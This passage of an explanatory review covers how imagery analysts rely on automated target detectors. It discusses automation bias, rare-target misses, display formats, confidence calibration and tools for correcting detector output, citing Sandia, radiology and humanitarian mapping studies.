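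Among participants who used the 50 percent accurate detector, those who later overestimated its accuracy had answered correctly on 67 percent of the images it got wrong, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. The first group may have searched less because they trusted the detector's boxes, or they may have missed how inaccurate the boxes were because they searched less.

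Matzen and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easy to notice and so remind people that the detector can be wrong. With a detector that was 90 percent accurate, participants caught 26 percent of the detector's misses when a third of its errors were false alarms and 44 percent when two-thirds were, but this trend was not statistically significant. Gastelum and colleagues recommend lower detection thresholds for nuclear inspection because people can correct a false alarm more easily than a miss.

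That advice suits a detector whose flags are mostly right, as they were at Sandia, where 64 of the 72 boxes drawn by the 90 percent accurate detector in Experiment 2 surrounded a T. In the previous section's worked example, only 18 of 517 flags were right even at the higher threshold. An analyst checking those flags would see that the detector makes mistakes without being reminded. Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitored a system while doing a second task. Frequent false alarms harmed their performance more than misses did, because they had to check every alert.

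### What instructions can change

Experiments 4 and 5 tested whether a sentence or two of instructions could make people catch more errors. The table shows the share of the detector's misses that each group caught.

| Instruction | 70% accurate detector | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 4* | | | |
| All images matter equally | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
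| Images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| *Experiment 5* | | | |
| Watch for any detector error | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for missed Ts | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Watch for false alarms | 19% | 31% | 38% |

The most helpful instruction was that correctly identifying the images without a T was the most important part of the task. It did not mention missed targets, but people could follow it only by searching the images that had no box, and they spent longer on those images. They found significantly more of the missed Ts than people told that all images mattered equally, but not significantly more than the group told to concentrate on images with a T.

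Explicitly warning participants that the detector might miss a T had no measurable effect. A general warning to look out for detector errors worked somewhat better. It raised the share of both misses and false alarms that participants handled correctly, compared with only asking them to classify everything correctly.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, obtained a similar result with mammograms. According to Matzen and colleagues, telling participants that relying on the computer's marks could make them miss a cancer had little effect. A much blunter instruction not to use the marks reduced errors where the marks were wrong, without making people miss more of the correctly marked cancers. Kunar and Watson found that the marks influenced what people reported even after this instruction.

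For an imagery office, "certify that this tile is empty" is probably a better instruction than "remember that the detector can miss things", because it gives the analyst something to do with an unflagged tile. But even with the best instruction in the table, participants failed to find about half of the detector's misses. Nobody in these experiments worked for more than one short session, so it is unknown whether the effect would last through a month of empty tiles.

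### Experts and novices

Recognising a T takes no special training, but imagery analysts spend years learning what their targets look like, so the Sandia team ran a second task with public photographs of real structures. The target was a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, waisted kind found at many power stations, and the distractors included smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated detector was right 80 percent of the time. Gastelum and colleagues compared novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with "a small number" of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

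Correct detector output helped both novices and experts, and it helped novices more. Wrong output, whether a false alarm or a miss, made novices less accurate than they were with no detector, but it did not lower experts' accuracy. Experts still handled false alarms better than misses, but they found unmarked towers about as often as they did without a detector.

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that false alarms did little harm in the letter task, where they lowered accuracy only when the detector was at its most accurate, but clearly hurt the performance of people searching for cooling towers. This is probably because a novice who looks inside the box may not know whether it shows a cooling tower, and so defers to the detector. Checking a flag is quick only for someone who can identify the target. The team's final report, *Assessing Cognitive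 Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that novices relied on the detector more than experts did on the hardest images.

The comparison is reassuring about experts, but it included so few of them that a moderate loss of accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. Matzen (2022), in *When Does Seeing Become Believing*, likens the experts to the people in the letter task and says that wrong output hurt neither group. That fits the results for false alarms, but the 2024 paper shows that the detector's misses did hurt the letter searchers. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, compared a nuclear safeguards task with a general search task and found different patterns of error. They conclude that a detector needs to be tested on the task its users will do.

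Other research also suggests that experts are more resistant to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for this bias, nine of which found it. Most of those nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing a task outside their job. The bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, as they did in all four studies that found none. The participants in the five experiments with letters were also online workers. They earned two dollars each, and Matzen and colleagues name their lack of motivation as a major limitation.

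Skill at the task also matters when the detector is real. *Assessment of Faster R CNN in Man Machine Collaborative Search* (Deza, 2019) tested how well people found small targets with and without a working detector. Observers who were good at telling targets from non-targets did better than the detector alone, but less perceptive observers did not, even with its help.

Analysts are not experts in everything they see. Gastelum and colleagues expect inspectors to behave more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment. Consistent with this, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that, before a short training session, working intelligence analysts were no better than the general public at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs. The analysts had no detector to help them, so the study does not show how they would have responded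 to a detector's mistakes.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the Sandia work with practising imagery analysts. The closest is a project involving the US Army Research Laboratory. The project used the same kind of letter search, online, and matched the detector's accuracy to each participant's own. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) announces the project and describes its design but gives no results.

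### Radiologists and unmarked lesions

Radiologists are the nearest well-studied equivalent to imagery analysts who review flags. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, first with simulated boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The boxes marked 80 percent of the lesions. Another 12 X-rays had a lesion but no box.

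One radiologist found eight of those 12 lesions without boxes and only two with them. The other two radiologists did slightly better with boxes; one found eight instead of seven, and the other found seven instead of five. The first radiologist agreed with the boxes in about 95 percent of all cases and accepted the false box on eight of the 12 lesion-free X-rays that had one. Agreeing with the boxes also gave this radiologist a score of 99 percent on correctly marked lesions, so an office that tested its readers only on images the detector had handled correctly would have rated this one the best.

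Eye tracking showed that when boxes correctly marked the lesions, the radiologists reached them sooner, spent almost five seconds longer on the image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study in which AI support made readers cover less of the breast. The two results may reflect different tasks, but neither shows how thoroughly people search when there is no mark. The sample of three readers and 12 unmarked lesions is also very small, but the results suggest that one reader can become dependent on the boxes while colleagues don't.

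Larger groups of untrained people had a similar problem. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which participants learned to look for cancers in mammograms. A correct mark helped them, but they missed many more cancers when the computer marked the wrong spot or marked nothing. In a related letter search by Drew and colleagues, wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common. Showing the marks only after a first search, or shading likely areas instead of boxing them, might reduce people's dependence on the marks.

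A chest X-ray is easier to search than a satellite scene. Two of the three radiologists covered 70 to 90 percent of the lungs in about 15 seconds. An analyst can't cover 100 square kilometres that quickly, so she has a stronger reason to use the flags to choose where to look.

### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar recounts that in the experiment that established the effect, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal workload, trained readers missed the cancer 30 percent of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners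 among those affected and calls the effect stubborn.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their discriminability (d′ in the first section) did not change measurably, so they had become more reluctant to report targets rather than less able to distinguish them. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

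A high threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Kunar describes evidence that when targets are rare, people also stop searching sooner and more often never look directly at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10 and 50 percent of images and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

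Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Expertise may therefore protect analysts from false flags more than from the boredom of empty images. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Analysts rarely get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how strongly the effect applies to them.

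In another way, laboratory experiments understate the problem, because targets are more common in them than among the images a good detector leaves unflagged. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5 percent of images. In the previous section's worked example, targets were present in 0.2 percent of all tiles, but in only 2 of the 9,483 tiles that the detector left unflagged, or 0.02 percent. A good detector makes targets rarer among the unflagged tiles, where the analyst has to look for its misses. The Sandia participants who caught 37 percent of misses had a far easier task, because roughly one in five of their unboxed images contained a T.

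The effect also applies to the flags. At the higher threshold in the worked example, 3.5 percent of flags were right, which is within the range where people in experiments are reluctant to report a target. An analyst who has rejected 30 flags in a row may reject the next one too, even if it is correct. People are probably less prone to this when judging one marked object than when searching a whole scene, but this could not be tested with the Sandia boxes because most of them were right.

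### Combining the detector and the analyst

A short formula shows how the two jobs add up to the share of targets that the detector and the analyst find together:

team detection = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the detector's hit rate, a is the chance that the analyst confirms a true flag, and b is the chance that she finds a target the detector missed. The first term covers the targets the detector flags and she confirms, and the second covers those only she finds.

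The following illustrative example assumes a detector that flags 90 percent of targets and an analyst who confirms 98 percent of the true flags, which is close to the Sandia participants' rate. The values of b come from the same participants' letter searches.

| Search of unflagged images | b | Team detection | Missed, per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as an unaided person's | 0.74 | 95.6% | 4.4 |
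| As in Experiment 3, with a 90% accurate detector that made only misses | 0.37 | 91.9% | 8.1 |
| None | 0 | 88.2% | 11.8 |

Even if it never searches the unflagged images, this team finds more than the 74 percent that unaided people found. So a good detector can raise an office's overall results while its analysts get worse at catching what the detector misses. But the number of missed targets nearly triples from the top row to the bottom row, and an office that looks only at its total finds would not see this.

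Searching beyond the flags matters much more when the detector is weaker. If the analyst checks only the flags, the detector has to find about 76 percent of targets for the team to match an unaided person. If the analyst also finds 37 percent of the targets the detector missed (b = 0.37), the detector needs to find about 61 percent. Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to aim for reasonable performance instead of chasing small improvements, since even boxes that were right half the time helped. That result comes from comparing Experiment 2, which required participants to have a record of high-quality work on the platform, with Experiment 1, which didn't. In the later experiments, which also didn't require such a record, groups with a 70 percent accurate detector scored between 80 and 91 percent overall, against 80 percent without boxes, so the lowest-scoring group gained almost nothing.

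The value of a is as doubtful as that of b. If long runs of false flags led the analyst to confirm only 80 percent of the true ones, the figure in the middle row would fall from 91.9 to 75.7 percent. An unaided person searching for such rare targets would probably also find fewer than 74 percent, so the detector might still be worth having.

In practice, b also depends on which targets the detector misses. At Sandia, the researchers chose the misses and matched the images so that an unmarked T was no harder to see than a marked one. A real detector and a person are both more likely to miss a truck half hidden by trees than one in an open car park, which would lower b. But fresh snow may cause a detector trained on summer images to miss targets that an analyst can still find easily, which would raise b.

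Raising b takes time that few offices have. At 100 to 250 tiles a day, searching the 9,483 unflagged tiles in the worked example would take between 38 and 95 analyst-days. An analyst with a b of 0.74 would usually find at least one of the two remaining targets, but would miss both about one time in 15. Most offices will search only a small part of those tiles, and b is zero for the tiles that nobody opens.

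## How flags and confidence are shown on the image

Most of the flags in the experiments above were boxes, but software can also present a detector's output as shading, a number, a pair of images or a sentence. Each format shows only part of what the detector computed.

| Display | What it tells the analyst | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Where the detector found a likely target | How far the score was above the threshold, and anything that scored just below it |
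| Graded shading | Which places scored higher than others, including weak candidates | Exact scores, the edges of the object and, if the colour is strong, detail on the ground |
| Numerical score | How strongly the detector rates one object | Which features produced the score, and whether 0.8 really means 80 percent |
| Before-and-after pair | The change itself, which she can judge with her own eyes | Anything that arrived and left between the two dates |
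| Written explanation | A reason she can check against the picture | Whether the score really depended on that reason |

Explanations are the hardest of these to check. Some software highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found that these highlights often misled users of models that answer questions about images, because they marked the relevant part of the picture even when the answer was wrong. Similarly, a highlight that fits neatly over a shed means that the shed affected the score, but it isn't evidence that the shed houses a launcher.

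*The message matters* reports that people searching mammograms for rare cancers found more or fewer depending on how the computer's message was phrased. The messages differed in how certain they sounded and in whether they appeared on every image or only on suspicious ones.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Suppose an office checks 100 flags scored 0.8 and 100 scored 0.3. If the detector is calibrated, about 80 of the first group and 30 of the second will be real. If only 40 and 10 are real, the detector is overconfident. Its scores still rank the flags usefully, but an analyst who takes 0.8 literally will confirm too many.

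A calibrated detector can lose its calibration when the prevalence of targets changes. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the flag is real. If the office uses the detector in a region where the odds of meeting a target are a tenth as high, but targets and everything else look the same as before, those odds fall to 0.4 to 1. Only about 29 percent of the flags scored 0.8 are then real, and the analyst can't see this on the screen. The office would have to check a batch of flags from the new region and rescale the scores.

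It is less clear that calibration helps people search. In *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence score in a visual search task. Random scores probably harmed performance, and non-random scores probably kept people accurate over time better than no scores did. But appropriate scores helped no more than scores that were consistently too high or too low. Perhaps participants used the scores mainly to compare flags with one another, which works as long as the order is right. If so, calibration would matter more to someone deciding how far a report can rely on a single flag.

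Making a box's outline fuzzier or more transparent can suggest low confidence, but it also makes the box harder to see, and a gauge beside the box adds clutter. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested gauges in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. Soldiers in virtual reality judged whether an approaching figure wore friendly or enemy camouflage. The figure had either a plain box around it or a box with a gauge above it, which was a bar or a row of ten dots showing a simulated algorithm's estimate of the threat.

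The gauges made little difference to overall errors. But for distant figures in the clearest camouflage, soldiers' "enemy" judgements were wrong about 18 percent of the time with the plain box and 33 percent with the dots. These estimates come from only 29 soldiers and are very imprecise. The researchers conclude that soldiers relied more on the gauge when they couldn't see the figure well. This meant relying more on the simulated algorithm at a distance, where it was least accurate.

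### Shading against boxes in satellite images

In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) compared shading, boxes and no marks on real satellite images, using a real detector. The target was a McDonald's restaurant of the classic design, which most Americans can recognise. They collected greyscale images 1,000 pixels on each side, with at most one restaurant in each, and took the empty images from the same neighbourhoods so the roads and buildings would be similar.

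The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a 100-by-100-pixel patch contained at least part of a restaurant. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly flagged 88.6 percent of patches with a restaurant and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of those without one. They then ran the network on every possible patch of each image, assigned each probability to the pixel at the patch's centre, and smoothed the map. To shade an image, they made pixels with higher scores redder without changing their brightness, so the ground stayed visible. To add boxes, they drew a red square around each peak above 0.5.

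With so many patches, an error rate of 0.5 percent produced an average of six boxes per image. About 76 percent of the restaurants scored above 0.5, and a third of the images in the two main experiments had no restaurant, so only about one box in 12 can have been right. If the scores had been calibrated, more than half the boxes would have been right. These boxes were therefore much more like the flags in rare-target pre-screening than Sandia's were.

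In Experiment 5, every image contained a restaurant, and 84 people recruited online clicked until they found it. People who used both shading and unmarked images typically needed 5.4 seconds with shading and 9.7 without. Those who used both shading and boxes needed 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 with boxes. Participants averaged 3.6 wrong clicks per image with shading, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 with no marks.

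Experiments 6 and 7 each had 90 participants, who searched 36 images, 12 with each display, and could answer that there was no restaurant. In Experiment 6, a buzzer sounded after a wrong click and the search continued. In Experiment 7, participants gave one final answer, either a location or no restaurant, and only then learned whether they were right.

| | Shading | Boxes | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
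| Experiment 6: restaurants found | 70.7% | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| Experiment 6: average time on empty images | 11.3 s | 9.6 s | 9.4 s |
| Experiment 7: restaurants found | 34% | 29% | 18% |
| Experiment 7: d′, all participants pooled | 2.70 | 2.49 | 1.90 |

The buzzer probably explains most of the drop between the two experiments. In Experiment 6, a participant could click on one red patch after another until one didn't set off the buzzer. Analysts have no buzzer, so Experiment 7 is the better guide to their work. In that experiment, shading beat boxes by five points, which was statistically significant, but when Kneusel and Mozer calculated d′ for each person, shading's advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

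Kneusel and Mozer write that in Experiment 7, people reported restaurants in more of the empty images with either kind of mark than with no marks, and that shading and boxes did not differ significantly. But applying the paper's formula to the detection rates and d′ values in the table gives false alarms on roughly 22 percent of empty images with no marks, 11 percent with boxes and 9 percent with shading. Either the d′ values or the statement about false alarms seems to be wrong.

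If marks did raise false alarms, people may have found more restaurants partly because they became more willing to report them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Experiment 5 everyone knew that every image contained a restaurant, and they still found it sooner with shading.

The extra time spent on empty images is a more definite drawback. At 1.7 seconds per empty tile, using shading instead of boxes on all 10,000 tiles of the earlier worked example would add nearly five hours. At Experiment 7's detection rates, the inspector would find one more of the 20 targets. An inspector would probably accept the extra time to find another target, but the estimate is rough because two-thirds of the images in these experiments contained a target.

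The participants were novices, and Kneusel and Mozer left open how much experts would benefit. No later study seems to have tested the same comparison with practising imagery analysts. Kneusel and Mozer also describe an experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, which found graded marks better than all-or-nothing ones. The graded marks were rings of varying darkness around clusters of coloured dots.

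*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), an earlier virtual-reality study by Gardony and colleagues, reported a less favourable result from 40 soldiers. Neither a yellow box nor a soft glow around the approaching figure made the soldiers more accurate. They rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 with no marks, and several said the glow hurt their eyes, perhaps because it seemed to flicker. But the scene was moving, and the glow didn't show confidence, so the study didn't test the main advantage of shading.

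### Why Sandia's boxes did better

Gastelum (2020) presented a Sandia letter-search experiment that compared unmarked images with five displays. Three displays marked the suspected T on the image itself with a box, a heat map or a mask. The other two, a histogram and a line of text such as "The target is in the top left quadrant", appeared beside the image. Marks on the image improved speed and accuracy more than displays beside it. Matzen and colleagues add that boxes led to better performance than the other displays.

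The two results are compatible if shading helps mainly by ranking many doubtful candidates. Sandia's images had at most one suspected target, and the researchers left the effect of confidence information for later work, so participants probably learned little from the heat map that a box wouldn't have shown them. A hint about which box to try first was much more useful to a participant looking at six boxes on a restaurant image, at least five of them wrong.

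The heat map may also have obscured details people needed to see. Sandia's Ts and Ls differed only in the position of a crossbar, which a patch of colour can blur but a box leaves clear. By contrast, Kneusel and Mozer's shading preserved the brightness of every pixel, and a restaurant with its car park filled much of a 100-pixel patch.

Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would take an experiment that varied the number of marks and the type of display on the same images. Until someone runs one, boxes seem better for a few flags that are mostly right, and shading seems better for many weak flags.

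### Badly placed boxes

A detector's confidence score usually refers to what the object is, not where its edges are. A detector can correctly give a building a score of 0.95 and still draw a box that cuts off one wing.

Engineers measure placement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is 0.5.

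In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, 2023), online workers counted animals in aquarium photographs. Some saw accurate marks, while others saw marks shifted to an IoU of 0.5, boxes plus an equal number of false ones, or only half of the boxes. Each condition had about 36 participants.

| Marks | Average counting error | Seconds per image | Trust, out of 100 |
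|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 64 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 63 |
| Accurate centre dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 58 |
| Shifted centre dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 64 |
| False boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 | 29 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 24 |

Shifted boxes added almost 13 seconds per image but didn't reduce counting accuracy or trust. False and missing boxes reduced both. Centre dots halved the counting error compared with accurate boxes, probably because neighbouring boxes overlap and form extra shapes that look like boxes. Dots may therefore be better for counting lorries in a crowded depot, but they would be useless for measuring a new foundation, where the analyst needs the edges.

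When the exact position of a box's edges matters, the display can show which edges are uncertain. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes on street scenes used in research on self-driving cars. In half of the study's conditions, the software coloured each edge from blue to red as the detector's uncertainty about its position increased. People who saw the colours averaged an IoU (a measure of overlap with the correct box) of 88.98 percent, compared with 88.28 percent for those who didn't, and took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7.

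These gains are small, and the time saving was not significant in the researchers' stricter analysis. The change in behaviour was clearer. People mostly adjusted boxes that were already well placed when there were no colours, but the colours led them to work more on the uncertain boxes and leave more of the blue ones alone. This saves time if the uncertainty estimates are good, but it also makes people less likely to check a badly placed box with blue edges.

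### Infrared and radar

Analysts can often recognise an object in an optical image by its shape and shadow. A thermal infrared image records heat, so a lorry with a cold engine may be hard to tell apart from the road. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a line of trees can reflect as strongly as a vehicle. The analyst therefore has much less evidence for judging a box around a bright blob than a box around a recognisable lorry.

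*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested boxes on radar images for the US Air Force. Twelve observers looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 images, once with four boxes on each image and once without. Every image showed the launcher with two other vehicles nearby. Overall, the boxes made observers more confident but no faster or more accurate. Observers did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles, and when all four boxes were wrong, they did worse than with no boxes.

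Analysts were more confident with the boxes but no more accurate overall. If asked whether the boxes helped, they might well have said yes, so analysts' opinions of a display are a poor substitute for measuring their results.

See and colleagues also describe an earlier radar study by Jauer and colleagues, in which operators designated 67 percent of targets correctly without help. A detector that produced three false alarms per image did not improve that figure, but operators reached 90 percent with one false alarm per image and 93 percent with none. Kneusel and Mozer's participants benefited from boxes even though at least five per image were false, perhaps because they found so few restaurants unaided that even inaccurate boxes helped.

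The evidence for infrared images is more limited. In a study by Becker and colleagues, which See and colleagues also summarise, observers rated the tactical value of 16 detectors that marked targets on infrared images. Only two scored above 50 out of 100. One found 70 percent of the targets and the other 90 percent, each with no more than one false alarm per image. The study did not measure how well observers performed with the detectors.

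A second sensor could help an analyst settle a doubtful flag. The Air Force planned to search with radar first, then use an infrared camera to check for a vehicle's heat at the likely locations. In their experiment, See and colleagues showed observers only radar images, so they didn't test whether an infrared view would have helped.

### Controls and information around the image

An option to switch marks off helps only if people use it. Kunar tested mammogram marks that appeared only on request, and few participants asked for them. People may be just as unlikely to switch off marks that are on by default. Kunar also found that when participants had to search before seeing the marks, they missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms.

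A more selective control lets the reader click on a suspicious spot to get the computer's score for that spot alone. Kneusel and Mozer cite a mammography study in which this gave better discrimination than ordinary marks. The computer helps the reader judge a spot but not find it, and on a satellite scene of 100 square kilometres, finding suspicious spots would be most of the work.

An adjustable threshold would let an analyst get more flags at an important site and fewer over open farmland. Gastelum and colleagues recommend a lower threshold and expect that peers and senior analysts will help dismiss the additional false alarms. They didn't test this, or whether analysts should adjust the threshold themselves. An analyst behind on her queue would have an obvious reason to raise the threshold, and nothing on her screen would show the additional misses. An office that offers this control should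 at least record the setting with each result.

Access to the unmarked image, its date and its source is another sensible feature with little direct evidence behind it. Kneusel and Mozer mention that mapping software often places a colour-coded map beside the original picture, but neither they nor the Sandia team tested whether access to the original helps people catch a detector's errors. The feature is sensible because an analyst deciding whether a pale rectangle is snow or concrete needs the date, and one comparing two images needs to know whether they came from the same satellite.

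A display of unexamined areas could show where the detector produced no result, because of cloud, missing data or the way the software works. Kneusel and Mozer's network needed a complete patch around each pixel, so it couldn't detect restaurants in the outer 50 pixels of an image. They cropped that border before showing anyone the images. If they had left it on, it would have looked the same as ground the network had scored as empty. Hatching such areas would make the difference clear and take little work, though none of these experiments tested it.

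The display could instead use an eye-tracking camera to show where the analyst hasn't looked. A basic version of this didn't help when researchers tested it (*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*), though the idea seems promising because people remember poorly where they have searched.

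## How analysts correct the detector and what happens to their corrections

An analyst can confirm a flag, which leaves the detector's output unchanged, or correct the output. To correct it, she can reject a flag on a water tank, relabel a "truck" as a launcher, redraw a box that cuts off part of a building, or add a target the detector missed.

A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons lets an analyst properly record false alarms but not other errors. If the detector has labelled a launcher as a truck, accepting the flag stores the wrong label, and rejecting it records that nothing is there. Neither button can record a missed target, because there is no flag to accept or reject. For that, the analyst needs a tool for marking a new spot on the image.

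When an analyst leaves an image uncorrected, she may have agreed with the detector, overlooked its mistake, or never looked at that part of the image. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of research on correcting outlines, therefore warns against treating the absence of a correction as acceptance. An office can reduce the ambiguity by having analysts submit an explicit "searched, nothing to change", but this takes time. In one experiment that Sporring describes, people needed about four seconds to judge an outline that they then left alone.

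A correction can fix the current map, help train the detector for later images, or both. Editing an outline on screen doesn't by itself retrain the detector.

### PulseSatellite and its successors

PulseSatellite was an early attempt to do both in humanitarian work. UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, developed it with UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre. One of its main uses was counting shelters in refugee camps. A camp can have tens of thousands of structures, and marking them all by hand can take several days.

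*PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes software that learns from analysts' corrections. The team first trained a model on images of 12 settlements, cut into tiles of 300 by 300 pixels and annotated by experts. The model outlines the shelters in a new camp, and an analyst corrects the outlines on some of the tiles. The software then trains the model further on the corrected tiles (fine-tuning) so that it adapts to this camp's shelters and terrain. The analyst can check the new results and export them if they are good enough. The adapted model stays in a menu as a starting point for similar places, so analysts can adapt a general shelter model to deserts, then adapt the desert model to a particular camp.

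In tests, fine-tuning raised the "completion rate" from 77.3 to 94.7 percent, with a final "user accuracy" of 94.4 percent. Logar and colleagues define neither term, but the first is presumably the share of real shelters that the model found, and the second usually means the share of mapped objects that are really there. If so, in a camp of 20,000 shelters the fine-tuned model would miss about 1,060 instead of 4,540. It would also mark about 1,120 shelters that don't exist, so the errors would nearly cancel in the total. The count would be accurate enough for ordering tents, but the map wouldn't be accurate enough for finding a particular family's shelter.

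The paper doesn't report how many tiles the analysts corrected or how long it took them, so the net saving is unknown. Camps also suit this method unusually well because a handful of tiles may contain hundreds of similar shelters, whereas the same number from a search for missile launchers would probably contain no launchers.

PulseSatellite had three active models in 2022, according to UN Global Pulse's *Inputs to UN-Space publication 2022* (2022), and UNOSAT had used the flood model in Nepal, Mozambique and Bangladesh. It is unclear whether anyone still uses PulseSatellite, but its work continues under DISHA, a partnership that UN Global Pulse leads. UN Global Pulse now offers a DISHA tool that maps refugee settlements with a Google model. UNOSAT began using another DISHA tool, which assesses damaged buildings, operationally in late 2025. UN Global Pulse counts 11 deployments in nine countries,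 including Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, where the tool scored more than 385,000 buildings.

The damage tool starts with a general model that shades the areas likely to be worst hit. As Bromley, Jauer and Matias explain in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*, analysts then label a sample of buildings by comparing images taken before and after the disaster. The software fine-tunes a second model on these labels and classifies the remaining buildings, and analysts correct the result before publishing it. In tests on nine past disasters, the first version let UNOSAT cover seven times as much area and cut the time for a preliminary assessment to a sixth of what it had been. The best models needed at least 500 examples of each class, and these are hard to collect where few buildings are damaged.

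Fine-tuning has since become optional, so analysts can now run the general model and check a sample of its assessment without training anything. For Hurricane Melissa, the AI assessments had r² scores of 0.84 to 0.94 against manual ones. If r² here is the usual squared correlation, it measures how closely the AI and manual damage figures rise and fall together from place to place. A model that found exactly half of the damaged buildings in every district would still score 1. The scores are therefore better evidence that the tool can help direct aid to the right districts than that it counts damaged buildings correctly.

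### Outlining an object with a few clicks

Click-to-outline tools are faster than redrawing an outline by hand. The best-known model for this is Segment Anything, trained on 11 million images. *BALD-SAM* (2026) describes a procedure in which the user clicks on a point inside the object and the model proposes an outline. The user then adds "include" clicks where the outline misses part of the object and "exclude" clicks where it extends beyond the object, until satisfied with the result. *ISRS-DETR* (2026), a tool for overhead images, uses one click on an object to outline others of the same class in the scene.

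Gelato, Sgaravatti and colleagues (2026), in *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing*, measured how much time a model saved in outlining snow avalanches on satellite radar images of Norway. They adapted Segment Anything to radar and built it into a web tool. The expert draws a box around the debris, and the model returns a probability for each pixel. The expert then sets a cut-off to get an outline and edits the outline by hand where necessary. Outlining an image took one to three minutes by hand and about 5 to 30 seconds with the tool. On 25 images that the expert outlined both ways, the median time fell by 60 percent.

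Only one geoscientist took part, who had worked with the researchers on the tool. The saving is more in drawing than in searching, because the expert has to find the avalanche before boxing it. With accurate boxes, the model's outlines had an average IoU of about 60 percent. When the researchers gave it the whole image as a box, it had to find the avalanches itself, and the average fell to 42 percent.

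Researchers evaluate many other tools in this field by counting clicks instead of measuring time, and they often simulate the clicks. Sporring describes a project that collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulator. When tested with it, outlining tools needed roughly 5 to 29 percent more clicks to reach the same quality.

### Asking about the least certain images

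In active learning, software chooses which images a person should label next, usually those on which the model is least certain. The idea is that a label that only confirms the model's prediction does little to improve the model. *Label Less, Learn More* (2026) applies active learning to models that run on board satellites. A person labels the images on which these models are least certain, and the labels are added to the training data.

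This method misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. If a detector gives a camouflaged launcher a score of 0.02, as it might for empty sand, software that sends analysts only the uncertain cases will never show them the launcher.

de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues (2026), in *iSAGE*, tested how much this matters with aerial photographs of a German town. The model had to assign every pixel to one of five classes, such as buildings, trees or cars. In each of five rounds, a person looked over the model's output and clicked on obvious mistakes, at most one pixel per class in each image. For comparison, the researchers let software choose the same number of pixels, either the least certain ones or random ones, and supplied the correct labels.

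| Who or what chose the pixels | Average IoU after five rounds |
|---|---|
| A person, looking for mistakes | 76.8% |
| Software, choosing the least certain pixels | 66.4% |
| Software, choosing at random | 66.6% |
| Nobody (every pixel labelled) | 76.7% |

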